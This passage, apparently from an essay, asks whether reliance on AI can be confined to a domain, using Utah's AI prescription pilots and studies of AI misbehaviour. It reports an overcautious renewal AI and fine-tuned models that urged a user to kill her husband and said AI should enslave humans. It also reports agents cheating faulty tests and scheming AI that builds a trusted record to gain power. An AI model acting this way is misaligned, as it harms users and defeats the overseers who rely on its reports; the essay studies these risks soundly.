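The patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system checks her prescription against a pharmacy database. She then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, any side effects, what else she takes and any changes in her health. If her answers fit the guidelines, the system sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes her to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts can send the renewal to one. Unlike Bean's participants, she doesn't have to guess what is relevant, because the questions are fixed, but she still has to answer them correctly.

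The agreement reduces supervision in stages, much as hospitals do with trainees. At first, a doctor licensed in Utah approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Next, doctors review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. In the last stage, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The first stage originally covered 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state later required 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can move on. This is sensible, because a good record with thyroid tablets is weak evidence of reliability with blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

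### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises early results that Utah published in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

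Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72. The first doctor would have questioned about six of those renewals, and neither doctor would have accepted about two of them.

The AI passed the other 28 cases to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these cases, or about nine.

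The 97% figure is generous because a case counted as agreement if only one of the two doctors approved it. Both reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI and both doctors could approve her blood thinner. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the prescription was safe, for the reason Goldman gives about experts who share a source.

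After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet. There were also too few patients to rule out rare harms. Even if 250 patients came to no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

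### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the programme only after it had opened. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

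The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This answers the worry about patients at that stage, but not about what happens when doctors stop approving each renewal in advance.

The board's chair, Alan Smith, had a more specific objection. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, says opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Some of it may, but that doesn't affect whether blood thinners belong on the list.

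Doctronic's best reply is that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be more thorough than what they replace. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) took a similar approach to whether the AI should need access to patients' health records, comparing the AI's information with what doctors routinely have when they renew. This is the right comparison. But unlike the Swedish trial, the early results include no group of patients whose own doctors renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, so they can't show which method makes fewer mistakes.

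### Who answers for a bad renewal

Each renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. Utah states in its published answers that this doctor is accountable, that the licensing standards for doctors are "untouched", and that patients keep their right to sue. Companies must also either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money.

However, the agreement says the state will not take action for unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal and relying on the AI, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or other health care providers. A patient could still sue, but the doctor's licence would be safe, so a doctor's signature on one of these renewals offers less assurance than one on an ordinary prescription.

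Courts may not hold the company responsible as they would a doctor, either. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled the question, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to.

It is also unclear which regulator is in charge. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under the state. They would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the AI has become a device that the FDA should oversee. Philosophers discuss much the same question when they ask whether AI is more like an instrument or an expert, but here the answer determines who has to check the system before patients use it.

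### From renewing to prescribing

In autumn 2026, Utah went further and let an AI start treatment. Nolla Health's app can prescribe creams and gels to adults with acne that isn't severe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app issues them. For the next 500 patients, doctors check the prescriptions daily after they are issued, and from then on they check a sample each week. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations.

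The app can choose only from treatments that people have already approved, so even a badly mistaken answer can't produce a prescription for a dangerous drug. Other rules exclude patients who are pregnant or under 18. If a serious harm occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. These limits don't depend on whether the AI detects that a case is beyond its ability, but they cover only dangers that someone anticipated.

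### How far this resembles consulting a specialist

| | Who fixes the domain | Who notices a case outside it | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography program | The manufacturer, under rules on intended use | The radiologist | The radiologist and screening programme, or the manufacturer for a faulty product |
| General chatbot | Mostly the user | The user, unless the chatbot declines or refers her | Possibly the company |
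| Utah's renewal AI | The state and the company, in a written agreement | The AI's own rules, reviewing doctors, pharmacists and the patient | The company and the named doctor, though no court has tested this |

To some extent, a cardiologist keeps to heart problems and recognises when a problem lies elsewhere, and he can lose his licence. He can recognise other problems because he studied the rest of medicine before he specialised. The mammography program has a specialist's narrow skill without this wider training, so a radiologist has to supply the wider knowledge. A chatbot has that knowledge, but nobody has fixed the point at which it should stop and refer the patient. Utah's AI has a fixed domain and rules for handing cases over, so it is the most like a specialist of the three, though a supervised one.

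A company can also change an AI much faster than a doctor changes. After the early results, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it too cautious. That may well be an improvement, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version, and the retuned one would start to approve borderline cases, where mistakes are most likely. It would therefore need a fresh review, as a surgeon with a new privilege does, even if its list of drugs hadn't changed.

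A patient can rely on an AI much as she relies on a specialist when an institution has tested it for her kind of case and ensured that someone can catch its mistakes and that someone is accountable for them. If she asks a general chatbot about her dizziness, it is largely up to her to judge whether it is reliable for her case and to catch its mistakes. She also has to work out which facts to mention.

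## Whether reliance on a highly capable AI can be confined to a domain

Systems far more capable than Utah's renewal AI could advise people on tax, heart disease or computer security, and it would be convenient if people could rely on them in a few fields without trusting them in general. The argument that they can starts from human specialists:

1. People rightly rely on specialists in their own fields without trusting them about everything.
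2. What justifies this reliance is that specialists have passed tests of competence, have good enough motives, signal their limits and face sanctions from outside.
3. A highly capable AI can meet these conditions in some fields.
4. Therefore, people may rightly rely on it in those fields.

The first premise is hard to deny. Patients take the tablets a cardiologist prescribes without relying on him for financial advice. In the second premise, "motives" needs a looser meaning for AI, since current systems probably have no goodwill. It can mean the stable tendencies that shape what a system does when its instructions don't specify what to do. In this sense, a chatbot that flatters its users has poor motives, whether or not it has desires.

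The conclusion is only that some such fields exist, and breast screening looks like one. But a mammography program can only score mammograms, so nobody has to confine it. A highly capable AI can work on almost any subject, and the same training shapes its skills and tendencies in all of them.

### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

People will most want a highly capable AI for work they can't do themselves, and often they can't check such work either. If an AI misreads a scan, a later operation may reveal the mistake. If it designs a pension reform that takes 40 years to play out, nobody can wait for the result before deciding whether to follow its advice. Examiners can mark only tasks whose results they can judge, so relying on the AI for other tasks assumes that success on the marked ones predicts success on the rest.

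In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers checking the work to be the main difficulty in testing advanced AI on very long projects. He points out that in some fields, checking a project that represents years of work would itself take months or years, because the reviewers would have to master the same large body of confusing ideas.

Economists also give pension advice that nobody can check for decades. People accept it partly because they know roughly what else to expect of a person who has done well in an economist's training. Greenblatt notes that they are much less familiar with how abilities and habits vary among AI systems. An employer who could learn a good deal about a human applicant from a trial week would therefore learn less about an AI.

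An experiment with small language models gives some evidence on whether the two kinds of ability go together. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised on maths problems, and a program checked its answers against the correct ones. Another practised on open-ended conversation, and a second model scored its replies by how much people would probably prefer them.

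| Practice | Maths problems solved | Programming problems solved | Win rate in open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Practice at maths carried over well to programming and partly to conversation. But the two trained copies scored almost equally on maths and programming, where a computer can mark the answers, while one scored twice as high as the other on conversation. The models were tiny by current standards, and another language model judged the conversations, a method that rewards pleasing replies more than sound judgement. The experiment shows that models with nearly equal scores on checkable tasks can differ greatly on other tasks, but it doesn't show how much the best systems differ.

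Greenblatt proposes measuring how an AI's conduct changes as its work gets harder to check. Developers could deliberately train a system with weak supervision, or only on short tasks, and then use much more careful review to see how it does on harder or longer ones. They could also remove a field's known results from the training data and then have the system work in that field.

Some invented figures show why this would be better than a single pass rate. Suppose careful reviewers find serious faults in 1% of an AI's one-hour tasks, 2% of its two-hour tasks, 4% of its four-hour tasks and 8% of its eight-hour tasks. If they review equal numbers of each, the AI passes about 96% of the time. But if the fault rate keeps doubling with the length of the task, 64% of its 64-hour tasks will have serious faults. Greenblatt doesn't expect real results to follow such a clean curve, and he doubts that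 tests of behaviour will provide high levels of assurance. These tests could justify relying on an AI for tasks a little beyond what people can check, but the justification gets weaker as tasks move further past that point.

Signals of competence can also be checked only on questions whose answers are known. AI models differ widely in how often they guess, but testers know this only because they asked such questions. If a model assigns an 80% probability to a reform having reduced poverty by 2065, nobody can score that estimate in time to decide whether to rely on it.

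### Narrow training with broad effects

When a surgeon learns a new technique, the hospital evaluates how she performs it but doesn't re-examine her honesty, because learning a technique doesn't normally change a person's character. Developers also teach AI systems new skills, usually by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. If the effects of fine-tuning stayed within that task, developers could test the new skill and rely on their old tests for everything else.

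*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effects of narrow training can spread far beyond the task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It told one user who was tired of her husband to consider having him killed, and it said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, while the original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

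They also tried several variations to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change, and Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intention the examples seem to imply. A model that learns to slip flaws into a stranger's program may be learning to act like someone who wishes people harm.

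When a person shows bad character in one field, others have reason to doubt them elsewhere, which is why distrust spreads so easily. Emergent misalignment looks like a case where that doubt would be correct. This doesn't mean every specialised AI is dangerous, since the models that learned to write secure code showed no such change. A few bad examples may not be enough to cause it either, as Betley and colleagues report another team's finding that the misconduct appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. That team also found that some further training on harmless examples notably reduced the misconduct, even when the examples came from a different field, so good conduct can also spread between fields.

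### How far the effect holds up

Several studies in 2026 tested how common emergent misalignment is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the insecure-code result on GPT-4o but found the effect consistently in only two of 12 openly available models. They also note that the original team chose its eight main questions because the answers were interesting. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

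The two susceptible models were the only ones that had both more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the usual training as assistants. Across all the models, the effect tended to be stronger in larger ones. This poses a problem for an argument about *highly capable* AI, although size is not the same as capability, and today's best models were trained differently from any of these.

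The two teams disagree about whether stopping training early would help prevent misconduct. Betley and colleagues followed one model through its training and doubted that it would, because the model's coding skill and its misconduct did not develop in an easily separable way. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misconduct usually appeared late. In five of the seven training runs where it occurred, they could have stopped beforehand and kept at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, they would have kept 75% and 87%. Their evidence covers more models, so early stopping probably does help. But a developer has to look for misconduct on unrelated subjects to know when to stop, and someone who assumes that narrow training has narrow effects would have no reason to look.

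*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment from narrow training, but the results depended heavily on small features of the examples. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could push a model into misconduct and back repeatedly. This sensitivity makes the effect less alarming as a sign of deep change in a model's character, but no easier to predict.

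Developers also need to know what *kind* of misconduct to expect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions from the same field as the training examples. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct often misbehaved in quite different ways. A hospital might tolerate a scan-reading AI that had become slightly rude but not one that had become slightly deceptive, and a single score wouldn't distinguish them.

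According to Domingues and colleagues, researchers still don't agree on why narrow training has these broad effects. Existing remedies reduce the effects but don't eliminate them, and some only hide them, so a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular cue appears.

A patient who consults an AI only about scans has reason to care whether it deceives people in conversations about marriage, because the same tendency could also affect the parts of a scan report that she can't check. She could ignore its misconduct on other subjects if it really stayed confined to them. After any new training, a developer therefore has to repeat the tests on other subjects as well as test the new skill, which is far more than a hospital requires of a surgeon.

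### Cheating that carries over

An AI can also pick up bad habits while it works, without any new training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem and some automatic tests, including a faulty one that rejected correct code. The instructions forbade code that merely tricked the test, but an honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault. Tricking the test is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

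Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When agents on the same model could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a second problem and an empty record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheating accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

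The experiment tested this carry-over only between programming problems, so it doesn't show that an agent that cheats at code will cheat at accounting. The difference also nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%, when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

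The jump from 7% to 94% matters more for the argument from specialists, because only the model's surroundings changed, while the model, the subject and the rule stayed the same. A developer who had tested the model alone and approved it for programming would have badly misjudged how it behaves in a team. The domain in which an AI can be relied on therefore has to include its working conditions. Hospitals apply a similar principle to doctors when they refuse to honour privileges granted elsewhere, but few surgeons would start falsifying results because one colleague had got away with it.

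### What replaces the threat of losing a licence

Losing a licence stops a dangerous doctor from practising, and the threat of it makes others careful. A developer can switch off a dangerous AI. But an AI has no career or savings to lose, so any threat has to be aimed at the company that makes it.

Companies respond to lost customers and lawsuits, most reliably when customers can see that something has gone wrong. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to make AI systems good at following instructions on short tasks with easily verified results. He is more worried about long tasks that are hard to check, where a company may not hear about its failures. Lawsuits have the same weakness, because a patient who never discovers that advice was bad won't sue over it.

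Withdrawing a widely used model is also a much bigger step than suspending a doctor. When a state suspends one cardiologist, his patients can see another. But if half the hospitals in a country use one model to read heart scans, withdrawing it would leave all of them without it at once. The regulator knows this when deciding whether to act, so the threat of withdrawal becomes less believable as more people rely on the system.

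Catching an AI agent's misconduct does not necessarily discourage other agents from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of 172 agents still cheated. The label was the only penalty for cheating. The cheats also showed other agents a method that worked, while correct code kept failing.

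Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. When one agent in a team cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents followed. That fell to 12 after an honest agent had posted one warning, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. These agents gave more weight to what the system rewarded than to what a colleague said about the rules, so a company would do better to fix the faulty test than to rely on warnings.

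Developers could try to give an AI something to gain or lose, such as credit it could spend later. This would work only if the system responds to rewards roughly as people do, which is one of the things that still needs to be shown. Permissions enforced by other software are more dependable, but they don't protect anyone from bad advice, because an AI needs only permission to answer in order to give it.

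### Advice that settles other questions

Even if an AI is excellent in its own field and is used only there, its advice can affect decisions in other fields. Suppose a hospital uses an AI only to forecast how many heart patients it will have next winter. The hospital divides 100 nurses between the heart ward and the cancer ward in proportion to the number of patients. Each ward will actually have 500 patients, so each should get 50 nurses. If the AI forecasts 600 heart patients, the heart ward gets about 55 nurses and the cancer ward about 45. Cancer patients will then wait longer for help, even though the hospital never asked the AI about cancer.

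Human specialists have this kind of influence too. A cardiologist who tells a patient to avoid stress may lead her to give up her career, though he knows nothing about her job. But if she asks whether she can afford to retire, he will probably send her to someone else. A general chatbot can answer that question in the same conversation and the same tone, and then help her write her resignation letter. She may have meant to rely on it only for advice about her heart, and she never decided to rely on it for more.

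Limiting the subjects an AI advises on therefore doesn't limit what its advice affects. The hospital could limit the forecast's effects by asking the head of the cancer ward to challenge it, or by working out how it would divide the nurses if the forecast were 20% wrong. Both precautions require someone to notice, before relying on the forecast, whose interests depend on it.

### Deferring on some tasks and not others

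Even with these difficulties, people have options between trusting an AI with everything and not using it, and Greenblatt describes a range of them. Under *full deference*, people use and trust an AI for everything, and could not stop it from doing great harm if its aims turned out to be bad. Under *partial deference*, people might defer to it in some fields where its work is hard to check, keep doing the work themselves in others, and retain some weak safeguards. They can also decide task by task, deferring fully on some and treating the AI with suspicion on the rest. He expects this task-by-task approach to matter well before full deference does.

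In his example, a company can safely rely on its AI for everything except strategic decisions. People could keep making those until a later system was good enough to take over. This is close to the approach that the argument from specialists supports, and it suits cases where the AI's weakness is a missing skill.

It suits cases of bad motives much less well, and Greenblatt deliberately sets most of these aside. To concentrate on other problems, he assumes that nobody has tampered with the AI's training, that it doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test, and that other work has already dealt with *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. He says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. His proposal therefore shows how to divide the work if the AI's motives are good enough, but gives no reason to think they are.

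Scheming would be especially damaging to reliance within a domain. An AI that wanted more power would have reason to read medical scans perfectly for years, because a perfect record would persuade people to let it do more. Swindlers do the same when they repay several small loans before asking for a large one. A good record in a narrow field is strong evidence of an adviser's skill in that field, but weak evidence of its intentions if it knows that people will use the record to decide how far to trust it.

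### Comparing the AI with the people it would replace

Another reply is that these worries rest on a standard no human meets. Tired doctors miss things, and human supervisors sometimes approve work without reading it. On this view, developers should hand a task over to an AI once it is more capable than the people it replaces at everything the task requires, and at least as likely as they are to keep behaving as well as in tests. Whether the AI is safe in an absolute sense is a separate question.

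The comparison is fair, and it may be decisive for a village with no cardiologist within 200 miles. But it has to account for the mistakes that copies of an AI share. A second opinion from another doctor will often help because doctors probably have different blind spots, but every copy of an AI has the same ones. An AI that makes slightly fewer mistakes than the average doctor could therefore still be worse for patients who have a condition it overlooks.

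For long tasks that nobody can check, some supporters propose handing work over to AI in small steps. People would test an AI on projects lasting three months. If it did well, that AI would test a successor on projects lasting six months, and so on up to projects lasting decades. People would not have to trust a system very far beyond the evidence at any step.

But small risks add up over many steps. If each handover has a 98% chance of preserving good conduct, the chance that 20 in a row will preserve it is about 67%. Supporters answer that errors needn't accumulate, because each system could find and repair the faults of the next. That depends on the first system being good at noticing faults, which people have to train it to do. If they can't tell good arguments from bad ones on some subject, they can reward only the arguments that convince them, and the system may learn to be convincing.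 Each successor would then be checked by a system with the same weakness.

Greenblatt similarly hopes that a good enough first system would make later ones wiser and better behaved. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but says nobody really knows how good the first system would have to be.

### When a proof replaces trust

In mathematics, people can sometimes use an AI's work without trusting the AI. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the motives and past record of whoever produced it do not matter.

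This already works for research. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in fields including geometry, group theory and cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing at the company's prices. The model then wrote a version of each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so nobody needed to ask whether its success at school mathematics predicted success at research, the kind of question that causes so much trouble in other domains.

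The proof checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about the ten results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, though he thought they were holding up well. In medicine, for instance, a program could correctly prove that a drug has never harmed a patient over the age of 150, because there are no such patients. A doctor who read only the words "proved safe" would be badly misled.

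People can also overstate what a sound proof shows. OpenAI announced on a press call that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. When the company published the proof with a Lean version, the result was narrower than the announcement had suggested, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026). A proof checker could not have caught this, because it checks the proof and not the announcement. Mathematicians could catch it by reading the theorem's statement, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

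The method can also be used outside mathematics. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests using it to show that a set of security rules is consistent, that an automated contract can't cost its owner more than a certain amount, or that a critical program is correct. A hospital could in principle demand a proof that a drug pump's software will never exceed the maximum dose, but it could not get a proof that the maximum is right for a particular patient, because that depends on facts about her body and how much risk she wants to take.

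Proof therefore works where people can say exactly what they want. This overlaps with a rule proposed for AI agents, that nobody should delegate work unless someone can check the outcome precisely. In such cases, proof confines reliance better than any licence does. But people most need an adviser's judgement when they can't say exactly what they want, and then they still have to rely on tests, motives and sanctions.

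### The pressure to widen the domain

If an AI does well in a narrow field with all these precautions, people have a reason to use it for more. In Utah, less than a year passed between the first AI that could renew prescriptions and the first that could start a treatment, though different companies made them. Each extension may be sensible, and a good record with one task is often some evidence about a similar one. But many small extensions can take an AI far from the task people originally tested, without anyone deciding that it should go that far.

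Competition adds to the pressure. Greenblatt argues that as AI improves, refusing to defer to it on more and more decisions becomes uncompetitive and eventually infeasible. A hospital that pays radiologists to read every scan will have higher costs than one that doesn't, and it will lose money if patients can't see that it's safer.

Human checking also gets harder as the amount of work grows. If AI agents complete 6,000 tasks a day and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take 500 hours, or more than 60 people working eight-hour days. An organisation with three reviewers will approve most of the work unread. It will formally still have human oversight and a limited domain, but it will have deferred to the AI on nearly everything, perhaps without noticing when it began. Greenblatt thinks that external restraints on AI systems will stop working once the systems are capable enough,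 so the organisation could not count on software limits to make up for the missing reviewers.

Human specialists create less of this pressure because their limits are partly natural. A cardiologist has limited hours and would need years of study to become a tax lawyer, so his patients rarely have to restrict him to cardiology. An AI that reads their scans may already be able to do their accounts as well, at almost no extra cost. Confining it to scans depends on people continuing to choose that limit, even after the AI has started to save them money.

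People can more easily refuse to extend their reliance on an AI to another domain under a rule written before the AI's first success. Utah's requirement of a separate review for each group of drugs is a modest example.
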